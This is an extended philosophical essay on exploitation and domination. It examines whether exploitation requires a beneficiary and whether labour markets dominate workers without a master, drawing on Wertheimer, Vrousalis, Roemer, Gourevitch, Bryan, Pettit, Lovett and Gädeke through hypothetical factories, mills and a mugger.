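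Malmqvist and Szigeti think that many cases fit neither description. They imagine an elderly man who hires a poor migrant woman to do his housework. He tells her openly that the work will be hard and the pay very low, and she accepts because she has no better way to earn a living. They then vary the story by giving him different sons:

- **The fortunate son** lives elsewhere and receives some of the money his father has saved. He did not ask for it and has no idea where it came from.
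- **The exacting son** keeps asking his father for money. When his father says that the household costs too much to run, he tells him to lower his costs and adds that he does not care how. He takes the savings knowing perfectly well how his father made them.
- **The son at home** suggested hiring the woman. He interprets between her and his father, enjoys her cooking and wants the arrangement to continue.

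All three gain from the woman's work, but Malmqvist and Szigeti do not think that gaining makes someone an exploiter. The fortunate son has done nothing wrong, though he arguably owes the woman something once he learns the truth. The exacting son is complicit and deserves blame, but he does not set her wages and cannot dismiss her, so he is not her exploiter by either Wertheimer's test of fairness or Vrousalis's test of domination. Only the son at home acts together with his father, and Malmqvist and Szigeti hold that people who do this can be exploiters even if they make no deal with the victim.

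The factory could have beneficiaries of each kind. A shopper who has never heard of it is like the fortunate son. A brand that demands a lower price every season and asks no questions is like the exacting son. If the brand found the factory, trained its managers and sends someone every week to check on production, it is closer to the son at home.

The father in these stories still benefits, however, because he gets his house cleaned and has the savings before he passes them on. Vrousalis's kindly capitalist, who gives all her profits to charity, likewise has the profits before she gives them away. She still has to get as much labour out of her workers as she can, or she will fall behind her competitors, and Vrousalis treats her like any other capitalist. Both cases differ from that of the owner who breaks even, who never has a profit to give away.

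This is a problem for any account on which the exploiter must be the one who gains. The owner has power over the women but makes no money from them, while the brand makes money but may have no direct power over them. If the owner and the brand act together, we can say that they exploit the women jointly. If they don't, such an account may imply that nobody exploits the women, even though their low pay is making the brand rich. It seems better to require only that somebody gain.

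The looser wording also has an odd consequence. Suppose a charity finds the shirts with the bad dye at the dump, washes the dye out and gives them to people who need them. Somebody has now gained from the women's work, so the owner counts as an exploiter because of a kind act he never heard about. We could avoid this by counting only gains that the owner intended or could have foreseen, but that would make his state of mind part of the definition again.

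### Competition takes the profit

The owner may reply that he cannot afford to pay more. *The market, competition, and structural exploitation* (Kuch 2019) explains how competition can push people to exploit others even if they did not start out greedy. Any factory can lose its orders to a cheaper rival. Owners don't know what their rivals are planning, so aiming only to cover costs is risky. A factory with money in the bank can buy better machines or survive a price war. Owners therefore often have to aim for the largest profit they can make just to stay in business.

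Sooner or later, an owner in difficulty cuts wages or lengthens the working day. This gives him an advantage, so the other owners must do the same or risk losing their businesses, their income and their standing in the city. Kuch borrows Max Weber's phrase "masterless slavery" for this kind of pressure.

Competition can remove the owners' profits without removing every benefit of underpaying. Suppose the wage cuts continue until every factory in the city pays $4 and sells its shirts at cost. The owners as a group are no better off than before the cuts, and may be worse off. But each owner still gains by underpaying, because he would have to close if he alone paid $7. Brands and shoppers also gain, because shirts are cheaper.

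It also causes trouble for Wertheimer's test. If $4 has become the normal wage in a competitive market, it may also be the fair wage by that test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem for the neoclassical economists A. C. Pigou and Joan Robinson, who held that employers exploit workers when they pay them less than the value their work adds. Under perfect competition employers cannot do this, so exploitation becomes impossible by definition. According to the encyclopedia, a conclusion of this kind should rest on a moral argument.

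Wertheimer could answer that the women's market is nothing like his hypothetical one, because the women are under severe pressure to take whatever they can get. This is a good answer, but it means that we can learn little about whether the wage is fair from the number of factories competing for workers.

Vrousalis thinks that exploitation can occur even when buyers compete for someone's labour. He imagines a woman at the bottom of a pit in the desert. One passer-by offers to pull her out if she will work for him for the rest of her life for $1 a day, and another offers her $2. She accepts the second offer. Vrousalis thinks that the second passer-by still exploits her.

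When a whole industry behaves like this, many philosophers call the exploitation structural, but they mean different things by the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zwolinski calls exploitation structural when it results from unjust "conditions that lie in the background of the exchange". An example might be a law that drove the women's families off their farms. Yet he concludes in *Structural Exploitation* that background injustice should play "fairly little" part in judging whether a sweatshop exploits its workers. He also thinks such injustice typically gives no special responsibility to the sweatshop or the multinational companies it supplies. He thinks we should mostly look at how the owner treats the women, given the choices they have.

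McKeown would look at the women's position in the world economy, because her definition concerns what groups of lower standing have to give up to groups of higher standing. She calls this their "productive powers", since the traditional Marxist term, productive labour, leaves out unpaid work such as housework and care. Her definition can apply even if the factory owner earns nothing, as long as brands or richer customers benefit from the women's work. Like Young's account of exploitation, on which it draws, it requires some group to benefit, so it does not cover a case in which the women make shirts that nobody can use.

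Wollner (2019), in *Anonymous exploitation*, departs furthest from the picture of one person exploiting another in a single deal. He argues that either the exploiter or the exploited can be a group agent, such as a company, or a group too loosely organised to be an agent. He also thinks that structures can be exploitative. According to the encyclopedia, he means that a structure can put someone in a position where, to earn as much as possible, "she has to take unfair advantage of others". Ferguson and Vrousalis (2019), in *Exploitation and the social economy*, report that Wollner thinks this broader idea is closer to what people resist when they protest against exploitation.

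Wollner's description fits the factory owners well. It is about what their position rewards, so it could still be true of them in a year when bad dye ruined every shirt in the city and nobody earned anything. But the position must normally bring in some revenue. If underpaying people never earned anyone anything, no owner would have to do it to earn more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises against saying that the market itself exploits the women, because a system that makes people exploitable does not thereby gain anything. If an exploiter must gain, the market at most explains why brands and owners are able to exploit the women. Kuch's account is consistent with this, because the exploiters in it are still people. On his view, exploitation is structural when people exploit others often and seriously, when the rules of an institution explain why they do so, and when they can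 be assumed to have brought some moral standards with them.

Wenner and Gray (2026), in *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory*, criticise how philosophers have framed the sweatshop debate. Many writers take poverty and other background injustice as fixed and ask what a factory owes its workers in the meantime. Wenner and Gray call this approach static non-ideal theory, and it often leads to modest demands. Jeremy Snyder, for example, thinks that employers need only come as close to a living wage as they can while still having an incentive to hire people in poor countries. Zwolinski has opposed stricter labour rules because companies might move the jobs elsewhere.

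According to Wenner and Gray, these arguments assume that a company owes a worker nothing before it makes her an offer, and that whether she benefits should be judged against her situation at that moment. They object that powerful companies continually help shape that situation and profit from it. Gray (2020), in *Rethinking Micro-level Exploitation*, had already argued that we cannot take exploitation in employment seriously as a moral wrong with theories focused on single transactions, and that we should look for a structural theory.

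Wenner and Gray's argument is a good reason to be suspicious of cases in which nobody seems to gain. It does not show that someone must always gain, and they do not offer a theory of exploitation. An auditor who looked only at the factory's books would find that the owner made no money, but if she also looked into the brand, she might find that it had lobbied against a minimum wage in the city and was saving money at hundreds of factories, including this one.

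### Counting hours instead of profits

One kind of definition of exploitation does not require anyone to gain. It comes from John Roemer's work and was developed further by Roberto Veneziani and Naoki Yoshihara. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it non-relational because it defines what it is to be exploited and what it is to be an exploiter, but not what it is for A to exploit B.

The test compares the number of hours a person works (G, for what she gives) with the number of hours of labour embodied in the goods she consumes (R, for what she receives).

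- She is exploited if G is greater than R.
- She is an exploiter if R is greater than G.

Suppose one of the seamstresses works 100 hours. With her wages she buys food and other goods that took 60 hours to produce. Her G is 100 and her R is 60, so she is exploited, and the gap is 40 hours. Marx would have divided the 40 unpaid hours by the 60 paid ones to get a rate of exploitation of about 67 per cent.

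Suppose the factory is profitable and the owner does no work himself. His profit from this woman's labour buys him goods embodying 40 hours. His G is 0 and his R is 40, so he is an exploiter. The 60 hours she receives and the 40 he receives account for all 100.

Now suppose a fire destroys the 40 hours' worth of goods before anyone can use them. The seamstress has still given 100 hours and received 60, so by this definition she is as exploited as before. The owner has given and received nothing, so he is not an exploiter, and neither is anyone else. The definition therefore allows a person to be exploited when no one is an exploiter.

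Relational versions of the same idea give a different answer. Vrousalis sets out one in which an exchange between A and B is unequal only if B receives less labour than she gives and A receives more than he gives. After the fire, the owner does not meet this condition.

Roemer's best-known definition of capitalist exploitation is also relational. In a 1994 version, A exploits B only if, among other conditions, A would be worse off if B left with her own property. An owner who has paid a seamstress for shirts that burned would have been better off without her, so he does not exploit her under this definition. Roemer later replaced this condition with the requirement that A gain "by virtue of the labor" of B, which makes the need for a gain explicit.

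The result for the non-relational formula also depends on how we count the labour embodied in goods. A potter expects some pots to crack in the kiln, so the hours she spends on them count as labour embodied in the pots that survive. Similarly, if fires regularly destroyed two fifths of everything the city produced, the seamstress's purchases would embody 100 hours of labour instead of 60, and by this formula she would not be exploited. A single unexpected fire doesn't change the labour normally embodied in goods, so in that case the original result stands.

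A more basic worry is that the formula counts people as exploited when nobody has mistreated them. Imagine a farmer who lives alone and loses two fifths of her crop in a hailstorm. She has worked 100 hours for food that normally takes 60 hours to grow. Some of her work was wasted, but it would be odd to call her exploited.

A more familiar objection concerns taxes. Suppose a well-paid worker works 100 hours and consumes goods that embody 80 hours of labor, because the rest of her income goes in taxes to support people too ill to work. By the formula, she is exploited, and a bedridden man who works no hours and consumes goods that embody 20 is an exploiter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection against Marx's view that exploitation is a forced transfer of surplus value, but it applies just as well here.

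Some libertarians accept the conclusion about the taxpayer and say that governments do exploit people by taxing them. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen found this unwelcome. He worried that Marx's theory of exploitation relied on the libertarian idea that people own themselves and whatever they make. That idea would count against the welfare state as well as capitalism.

Another reply is that "exploited" is only a technical term in this theory. The encyclopedia says that the non-relational definition can be a useful tool for criticising social systems, even if people ordinarily use the word differently. The formula would then identify who works for longer than their goods take to produce, and showing that anyone has been wronged would take a further argument. This deals with the taxpayer and the bedridden man, but it weakens the verdict on the fire, because the seamstress would be exploited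 only in a technical sense, which leaves open whether she had a complaint.

Vrousalis points out that gifts also involve giving labour without getting any back, and nobody thinks this alone makes the giver exploited. In his 2019 paper, he therefore counts unequal exchange as exploitation only when it results from domination. The bedridden man does not dominate the taxpayer, so he does not exploit her. A libertarian could answer that the state dominates her, and the argument would then be about what makes a government's power legitimate.

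Vrousalis also considers measuring people's effort relative to how much effort they can make. He introduces this to deal with differences in talent, but it would help with illness too. Someone who can work only two hours a week, and does, could count as contributing as much as a healthy person who works full time. It would not help the bedridden man, who cannot work at all.

We could also use domination to save the formula in another way, by saying that a person is exploited if she gives more labour than she receives because somebody dominates her, whether or not anyone benefits. Vrousalis does not adopt this definition, because he thinks that exploiters must benefit. Under it, the seamstress would be exploited even after the fire, as long as the owner's power over her explains why she worked 100 hours for 60 hours' worth of goods. The farmer in the hailstorm and the generous giver would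 not be exploited.

Labour accounting can also miss cases that look exploitative. In one of Roemer's examples, a rich person hires a poor person as a servant for life, but because of their preferences for work and leisure, the servant consumes more labour than she gives. By the formula, the servant exploits her employer. Roemer concluded that we should look at who owns what instead of counting hours. Vrousalis agrees that the employer does not exploit the servant, but says that she still has a complaint against him if he dominates her.

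The accounts imply the following if the shirts are worthless from the start and no brand, customer or charity benefits from them.

| Account | Can there be exploitation without a beneficiary? |
|---|---|
| **Wertheimer**: unfair advantage in a deal | No, unless the profit the owner expected or the wages he saved count as a gain |
| **Vrousalis**: domination for self-enrichment | No, although the domination remains |
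| **Ehring**: no objective benefit required | Possibly, if achieving a goal is enough |
| **Zwolinski**: unjust background to a deal | No, since an unjust background does not replace the gain |
| **McKeown**: forced transfer between social groups | No |
| **Wollner**: positions that reward unfair advantage-taking | Possibly, in a year when the usual revenue fails to appear |
| **Roemer's relational definition** | No |
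| **Non-relational labour accounting** | Yes |
| **Labour accounting combined with domination** | Yes, if there is a dominator |

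## The labour market: domination without a dominator

The seamstresses had an obvious candidate for a dominator, because one man controlled the only tolerable wage in their city. Many workers have more choice. Nell, for example, is a weaver in a town with thirty mills. She left her old mill on Friday and will start looking for another on Monday. Over the weekend nobody can dismiss her, cut her pay or tell her to stop talking. But she has no savings, land or loom, so although she can turn down any particular mill owner, she will have to work for one of the thirty by the end of the month.

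If domination requires a particular dominator, it is hard to say who is dominating Nell this weekend. Some nineteenth-century American workers would have said that she was already unfree.

### The labour republicans

A small group of garment workers in Philadelphia founded the Knights of Labor in 1869, and it grew into the largest workers' organisation in nineteenth-century America. *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (Gourevitch 2015) places the Knights in the republican tradition. They saw an "inevitable and irresistible conflict" between wage labour and republican government, because citizens of a republic were supposed to be independent and wage workers spent their working lives under someone else's will. The Knights wanted to replace wage labour with cooperatives that the workers would own and manage together, and at their peak they organised thousands of these cooperatives.

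In 1887 the Knights were organising sugar workers around Thibodaux, Louisiana. Most of these workers were black, and many worked for bosses who had once owned them. In one parish, workers earned 50 cents a day in tickets they could spend only at overpriced plantation stores. A local Knight said the tickets made you a slave. Thousands of workers went on strike for higher wages and payment in money, and one organiser hoped they would soon lease a plantation and run it as a cooperative. The state militia broke the strike and forced the strikers into Thibodaux, where white vigilantes spent three days killing unarmed workers and their families.

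Money and cooperatives would have solved different problems. The tickets tied a worker to one planter. Payment in dollars would have helped her leave him, but she would still have had to work for another planter. Nell already has the freedom that dollars would have brought, but she lacks the independence that the Knights hoped to get from cooperatives.

Gourevitch (2013), in *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work*, defends the Knights' view against modern republicans, who he thinks lack an adequate idea of structural domination. He argues that workers like Nell have no reasonable alternative to working for an owner. They own none of the things they would need to produce anything for themselves, they cannot steal or count on charity, and although some of them may become owners, not all of them can. The labour republicans said that such workers "assent but they do not consent"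 to their contracts.

So far, this shows only that Nell has few options, which a flood could also cause. Gourevitch's next claim is that other people keep her in this position. He compares her with a Roman slave, who was subject to his own master but also to all the citizens who upheld the law of slavery and caught runaways. Most of those citizens had never heard of him. Similarly, the mill owners need only intend to defend a system in which a few people own the mills, even if they have no plans for Nell herself, so she has many masters even before she takes a job.

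Gourevitch and Pettit both require an intention, but Gourevitch's requirement is looser. In Pettit's early work, a person interferes with someone else only if they know, or ought to know, that they have power over that particular individual's choices. Pettit wanted to keep what people do to one another separate from bad luck and scarcity. For Gourevitch, the intention can be about property in general.

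### What counts as a way out

"No reasonable alternative" needs a definition. Nell might be able to live with her sister for a year, or sell pies in the street. Tom O'Shea objects that Gourevitch gives no way to tell whether options like these are reasonable. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, takes a test from G. A. Cohen, who thought an option is unacceptable if it is both worse than what the person does now and particularly bad. Serena Olsaretti suggests that any option is unacceptable if it means sacrificing a basic need. Starving is unacceptable by both tests. Selling pies might be acceptable or not, depending on how many people buy them, and Bryan accepts that some cases will be borderline.

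Some policies, though, could help Nell pass the test without changing who owns the mills. Robert Taylor favours strong competition between employers and a grant of capital for everyone, which he says would turn "all citizens into capitalists". Others propose a basic income. Alan Thomas wants the state to offer a job to anybody who needs one.

Bryan thinks these policies might not be enough. Nell might use her grant to buy a loom and work for herself at home. But if only the mill owners buy cloth in any quantity, she still needs their custom, and they decide what to pay. Bryan's own examples include app developers, who have to accept Apple's and Google's terms to get into their app stores. He also mentions the 238 American cities that competed in 2017 to host Amazon's second headquarters. Some offered tax breaks, and some even offered to rename streets.

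Bryan concludes that the central problem is dependence, and that having no reasonable alternative to a job is only one form of it. He adds what he calls the independent production criterion, which involves two questions:

- How far does a person rely on other people's cooperation or permission to meet her needs through productive work?
- How far can she make them take account of her interests when they decide whether to cooperate, and on what terms?

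Neither question mentions interference. Gourevitch had stretched that idea to cover forcing people into the labour market, but Bryan thinks dependence explains the case better. On his view, capitalists can have this power over workers they have never heard of, and even without realising it.

This repair makes the argument harder to refute, but it may also cover too much. A café owner relies on her customers, who can stop coming for any reason, and she cannot make them take account of her rent. It would be odd to say that they dominate her. Bryan could reply that dependence is a matter of degree, and he accepts that some small producers are free enough not to count as dominated. Perhaps the café owner is one of them because she could easily find other work. But if so, we still need to know whether someone has a reasonable alternative before we can tell whether her dependence amounts to domination.

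### Two mills

Gourevitch and Bryan both think owners have power over workers. William Clare Roberts reads Marx as saying that market forces dominate owners as well as workers.

A simplified version of the town has two mills, A and B. Both have a ten-hour working day, and the weavers earn a fixed daily wage. Either owner can lengthen the day to twelve hours. The table gives each owner's yearly profit in thousands of pounds.

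| | **B keeps short hours** | **B lengthens hours** |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps short hours** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A lengthens hours** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

The merchants buy a fixed amount of cloth and give most of their orders to whichever mill can promise more. If only one owner lengthens hours, that owner therefore takes orders from the other. If both do, they share the orders equally, as before, but each pays for extra lamp oil and unsold cloth.

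If B keeps short hours, A earns 3 by doing the same and 4 by lengthening his. If B lengthens hours, A earns 1 by keeping his short and 2 by lengthening them too. Longer hours are therefore more profitable for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both lengthen hours and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept them short. The weavers are also worse off, because they work two more hours a day for the same wage.

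According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marx, as Roberts reads him, sees two similarities between this kind of pressure and having a master. The first is that both limit how people decide what to do. A slave has to consider what his master wants before he considers what would be best, and an owner has to do whatever is most profitable, whatever else he thinks is worth doing, or lose his business to someone who will. The second is that there is no way to object. An owner can offer better or cheaper cloth, but he is still competing when he does. Marx himself wrote of "external coercive laws having power over every individual capitalist".

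The two owners fit this description fairly well. Both would prefer short hours, but their preference makes no difference. But a slave has reason to flatter his master, who might change his mind, while flattering the market is pointless because it has no will to influence. If domination is bad because it leaves people at the mercy of someone's will, comparing the market to a master leaves out what makes domination bad.

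The encyclopedia lists Vrousalis among the critics of Roberts's reading. His own theory suggests one reason to disagree with it, since he thinks capitalists under pressure from rivals still exploit, and so dominate, their workers. If we say that the market dominates everyone in the two mills, we may overlook that each owner loses some profit to competition, while his weavers lose two hours a day and have to spend them taking his orders.

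To separate the effects of competition from those of the owners' power, suppose the weavers take over both mills and run them as cooperatives, as the Knights would have wanted. The numbers in the table now stand for how well each mill's members do overall, counting both their income and how tired they are. Mill A's members still do better with long hours whatever Mill B does, so they vote for a twelve-hour day, and Mill B's members do the same.

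The weavers now own the looms, so they are no longer subject to Gourevitch's structural domination. They also have no bosses, but they still work twelve hours a day. On Roberts's reading of Marx, the market still dominates them. It seems more accurate to say that they are constrained, like the fishing crews who set out in the dark because the others do. They have good reason to want a law against twelve-hour days, but they are not at anyone's mercy. In the original example, they had the further complaint that they were at the mercy of the owners.

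### Pettit and Lovett's reply

The political theorist Frank Lovett says that "to be dominated is to have a master", and Pettit agrees. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says a dominator could interfere with someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misleading the person about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these things. Pettit's example of a dominator is an employer who could fire someone for speaking for or against the government, even if he chooses not to.

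Pettit adds that dominators must know about their power, because someone who does not know that he has the means to interfere is not really able to do so. The person he could interfere with need not know about it. This requirement conflicts with Bryan's claim that owners can dominate workers without recognising their power. It also rules out the market as a dominator, because a market cannot have knowledge.

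Pettit and Lovett treat a competitive market as a good example of people not being dominated. No single person sets the price of labour, and a worker can easily leave a bad employer for another. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) describe consumers as a "mere multitude". Their purchases change prices, but nobody plans the change. The owners of the two mills are also a multitude of this kind, though a very small one.

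Republicans can still criticise the structures that give people power. Lovett and Pettit say that structures can dominate "in a derived sense", by helping some people to dominate others. Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped keep slavery going, and employers who would not hire women made wives more dependent on their husbands. Lovett and Pettit think such people shared responsibility for the domination, even though the dominators were the slaveholders and husbands. Lovett and Pettit could say something similar about the laws that leave Nell without a loom.

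This is what Rafeeq Hasan calls the facilitation view. In *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, Hasan (2021) argues instead that institutions themselves dominate, so the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. According to the encyclopedia, he objects that the facilitation view makes domination independent of its social conditions. It treats a tyrant who uses law and custom to make people obey like a bandit who uses a gun, because both have uncontrolled power over someone's choices. Hasan thinks this leaves out an important feature of slavery, which is that people can live in a society where anyone might enslave them at any time, even if nobody has done so yet. Nell's weekend is a much milder version of that situation.

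Lovett and Pettit reject the suggestion that republicans ignore the structural basis of domination, and they call that view naive. But this does not fully answer Hasan. He can accept that they recognise social structures as causes of domination and still object that they treat them only as causes. (Gädeke, in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, has a related objection about social standing.)

*On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (Blunt, 2015) offers a partial compromise by distinguishing the source of domination from its site. The source is where the power comes from, which may be one person's strength or a social institution. The site is where that power restricts people, which may be a relationship between two people or the rules that everyone lives under. A slaveholder's power has a social source, because the law supports it, but its site is his relationship with the slave.

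Rules can also restrict people without giving any individual this kind of discretion. Blunt imagines a state with an established religion that bars members of other sects from the best universities. He calls an admissions officer who turns away a student under this rule an "agent of domination" but not a "dominating agent", because she has no power to decide the case differently.

This distinction helps explain Nell's case. Her next boss's power over her will have a social source, and its site will be their relationship. The property laws that lead her to work for him may be a second site of domination. But Blunt's definition still requires an agent who shaped the rules using power that the people subject to them could not check. A parliament of mill owners might be such an agent, but nobody made a rule that the two mills should work twelve hours.

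Blunt comes closest to domination without an agent in a thought experiment about apartheid. A lawgiver from outside the country imposes racist laws and then dies. Machines with no will of their own enforce the laws impartially, and nobody can reprogram them. The privileged group benefits, but it has no more control over the rules than anyone else. Blunt thinks this is at least possibly "pure" systemic domination. Software that manages workers is a more realistic case. Unlike the town's overall pattern of long hours, though, the apartheid laws began as someone's choice.

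### The coalition problem

Another reason republicans insist that domination requires a master is that they worry other people could nearly always band together against any individual. Keith Dowding called this the coalition problem.

Pettit and List answered that a group dominates only if it is organised enough to act as one. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that republicans cannot rely on this answer. Republicans say that a government dominates its citizens unless the people have the power to resist it. But the people are what Simpson calls a team, meaning individuals who can act together when the occasion arises but are not organised in the way Pettit and List require. A team able to bring down a government can also crush any one of its members. Simpson concludes that a citizen must be dominated either by the state or by the people.

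One of Simpson's examples is a Dalit, a member of a caste once called untouchable, drawing water from a village well. Within living memory, villagers from higher castes might have lynched him for this. In the example, they all now sincerely believe that caste is wrong, and he draws his water without thinking of danger. But only their convictions protect him. Republicans say that a slave with a kind master is not free, so it seems they must say the same about this man.

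Lovett and Pettit reply that people who could form a team do not always have a team's abilities. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past many houses. Any two of her neighbours would be strong enough to overpower her together, but none could do it alone. Even if two of them wanted to attack her, they could not act together unless each knew what the other wanted and both could see a way to do it. In a healthy society, even raising the idea with a neighbour is risky. Lovett and Pettit conclude that such neighbours do not dominate her.

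They contrast this with a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. A black man comes in, and all the other customers are white. The white customers all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the rest will help throw him out. In a later book, Lovett calls a group like this a latent team. It has already solved the problem of how to act together, or is about to, so its members dominate the man even if they do nothing to him.

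Latent teams matter in labour markets too. If all thirty mill owners understand that none of them is to hire a weaver who has led a strike, they may dominate Nell even when she is between jobs. Republicans can therefore explain what is wrong with even an unwritten blacklist. The two owners might also be a latent team if they meet for dinner every week and could easily agree on hours. But thirty strangers who each need weavers are not a team of any kind, and Nell still has to work for one of them.

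This answer is awkward in a case Simpson describes, where a slave has three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him if they joined forces. Lovett and Pettit accept that if the masters have no shared plan but could easily make one, the slave may have good reason to fear them. Yet they say that the masters do not dominate him as a team until they are able to act as one.

Strong people could overpower weak ones, and persuasive people could talk the gullible out of their savings. A theory that counts all such power as domination will have trouble explaining why domination is an injustice. Philosophers now call this general worry "cheap domination".

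However, the coalition problem does not apply to Nell in quite the same way, because it concerns what people could do together but probably never will, whereas she actually has to find a job. We can therefore say that the mill owners dominate her without also saying that the joggers' neighbours or the villagers at the well dominate anyone. But this view may still count too many other cases as domination. When people stop wearing hats, their separate decisions can put every hatter in the country out of work. If the combined effect of uncoordinated choices can be domination, it is hard to see why this would not be an example.

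Gourevitch can probably deny that the hatters were dominated, because the people who stopped buying hats were not defending a system that left hatters with nowhere else to go. Bryan would find this harder to deny, since the hatters did depend on customers who took no account of their interests. On Roberts's reading of Marx, the hatters are a fairly typical case of domination.

### Is the boss enough?

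*Up Close and Personal*, a paper for a political theory conference at Harvard, defends the simple view that the worker's dominator is her boss. Gourevitch objects that this view leaves out the other owners, who also dominate her. Michael Thompson, another critic, thinks that bosses don't really dominate anyone, because the market gives them so little choice.

Against Gourevitch, the paper argues that having to work for some owner is bad because it puts people under a boss. A worker usually loses far more by quitting than her boss loses by replacing her, and most contracts give managers wide powers over what she does all day. Anyone who objects to this already has a reason to object to the property system that leads to it, without also calling every owner a dominator. If we call owners dominators because they help to keep the system going, it is hard to exclude a think tank writer who defends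 private property or a worker who would uphold the law, since they help too.

This does not excuse the other owners. The paper compares two men in nineteenth-century Britain, when the law gave husbands enormous power over their wives. One is a husband who never uses this power and campaigns to abolish it, and the other is a bachelor who loudly defends it. Only the husband dominates a wife, but the bachelor may well deserve more blame.

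Thompson gives the example of a factory owner who can make more money by moving abroad, and says that the logic of the economy dictates the move, whatever the owner is like as a person. The paper replies that even if this were true of every business decision, the owner could still choose to sexually harass his workers or pressure them over politics. It also denies that competition forces his business decisions, since under Olsaretti's test, accepting a lower profit is unlikely to leave him below an acceptable level of well-being. The same test helps Gourevitch to show that workers have to take a job, but it also shows that owners usually don't have to pursue higher profits at their workers' expense.

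The numbers in the two-mill example support this reply. If owner A alone goes back to a ten-hour day, his profit falls from 2 to 1. He can bear that loss, so his weavers work the extra two hours because he prefers the money. Even if going back would ruin him, he could probably get a job in the other mill, and he would then be no worse off than Nell.

The paper is less helpful with the two cooperatives. It says that structural domination is bad because it leads to personal domination, but the cooperatives have no bosses. On this view, any complaint their members have about the twelve-hour day must be about something other than domination. That seems right to me, but it also means that a theory of domination cannot explain everything wrong with the hours in the original mills.

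### The price of doing without a master

Cicerchia (2022), in *Structural domination in the labor market*, describes this kind of domination as both "agential and structural". Gourevitch could say much the same, because his argument replaces one master with many. In Bryan's account, owners also have power, whether or not they know it. Neither Gourevitch's theory nor Bryan's is about domination when nobody holds the power. To find domination in that case, we need Hasan's claim that institutions dominate, Roberts's reading of Marx, or perhaps Blunt's account of machines.

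On these views, being dominated would no longer mean being at someone's mercy, so their defenders would need another way to tell domination from ordinary bad luck. Pointing out that people created the institutions is not enough, since people also created the fashion that ruined the hatters. Hasan may be able to draw the distinction for slavery and labour law, which treat some people as inferior or subordinate to others. It is much harder to draw for the two cooperatives, whose members are equals and all face the same competitive pressure.

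Pettit and Lovett avoid this difficulty, but they have to accept an odd result about Nell. If the thirty owners have no understanding among themselves, none of them dominates her on Sunday, but one will as soon as she signs a contract. She might reasonably say that she had lost her freedom before then, because she already knew she would have to sign one.

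## A mugger and an unowned slave: power and social standing

When Nell signs a contract on Monday, her new boss will have power over her, and the law will support it. Power and social support usually go together, but one can exist without the other. A mugger has power over his victim for a few minutes, although almost everyone else would take the victim's side. A slave whose owner has died without heirs may have no master, even though everyone around him agrees that anyone may take him. Philosophers disagree about whether these are cases of domination, largely because they disagree about what makes domination bad.

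### The mugger in the park

A man points a gun at a woman in a park and demands her money. Pettit counts this as domination. The gunman has stopped her from leaving with both her life and her purse. She also can't do anything else, including run, shout or pay him, unless he lets her.

Dorothea Gädeke argues in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* that the example is less clear than it looks. Republicans say that domination is a capacity, so the mugger shouldn't have to point his gun at people to dominate them. But then he seems to dominate everyone within range, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the woman he is threatening, domination depends on what he does, and the republican view is no longer very different from Berlin's.

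Pettit requires dominators to know about their power, which narrows the first reading by excluding people the mugger hasn't seen. The capacity must also be more or less ready for use, so a man who left his gun at home dominates nobody in the park. But the mugger will dominate the sunbather as soon as he sees him, and even then the sunbather seems much better off than the woman.

Gädeke's solution is to ask what makes the mugger able to rob people. His capacity is opportunistic if it depends on things like a gun and an empty path, and would vanish if a police officer came round the corner. It is robust if social norms and practices support it, so that it survives such changes. She imagines a sexist society in which people tolerate or even encourage the mugging of women but punish anyone who robs a man. There the mugger dominates the woman he is threatening and any other women he has noticed.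 He doesn't dominate the men, even if he could overpower them. In a society without such norms, he dominates nobody, though he is still a dangerous criminal.

On this account, domination always involves more than two people. Gädeke borrows Wartenberg's term "peripheral agents" for the others, who might include an officer who dismisses the woman's report and a neighbour who says she should have stayed at home. They don't dominate her themselves, but the mugger's power depends on them. The norms can be very local. For example, a school bully can dominate the children who like *Star Wars* if the other pupils and the staff accept his picking on them.

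The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Gädeke's view with a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South and robs an elderly slaveholder. The robber could beat the old man to death for refusing to pay. But the law treats the robber as property and protects the slaveholder, so the encyclopedia calls it very plausible that the robber is "the dominated and not the dominating power".

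The example clearly shows that the escaped slave is dominated, but it is less convincing as evidence that he doesn't also dominate the old man during the robbery. Gädeke accepts that one person can be dominated in one respect and dominate others in another. Pettit argues in his 2026 paper that someone who generally has little power, such as a mugger, can still dominate. In the same paper, he distinguishes dominating a choice from dominating a person. A dominated person lacks adequate security in basic liberties such as moving house or managing her own affairs. Pettit could therefore say that the escaped slave briefly dominates some of the old man's choices, while slaveholders dominate the escaped slave as a person. He doesn't say this himself, but it would explain why the robbery seems so minor compared with slavery.

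Gädeke rejects the view that there are two kinds of domination, one with social support and one without. She argues that no state can make crime impossible, so if every mugging were domination, even the best laws could only make domination unlikely, and republicans would be offering little more than a low risk of interference. She also thinks that a theory of domination should help criticise racism and sexism. If social support made no difference, a white man robbing a black woman in a racist society would be the same, in the relevant respects, as a black woman robbing a white man.

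Pettit can reply that he doesn't require complete protection, only enough security that people have no good reason to fear or defer to one another, and a city with few muggings may provide that. He can also call both robberies domination and still distinguish the victims, because the black woman, unlike the white man, is subject to other people's power even on days when nobody robs her.

A long kidnapping is harder for Gädeke to explain than a mugging. Suppose a kidnapper keeps a man in a hidden cellar for ten years, in a country whose police would arrest the kidnapper at once if they knew. The prisoner learns to read his captor's moods and thanks him for small favours. It seems strange to deny that the kidnapper dominates him. Gädeke calls an enduring kidnap a limiting case and says we should ask why the neighbours noticed nothing and the police did not respond. Sometimes the reason will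 be that nobody looks very hard for people like the victim, but it may just be that the cellar was well hidden.

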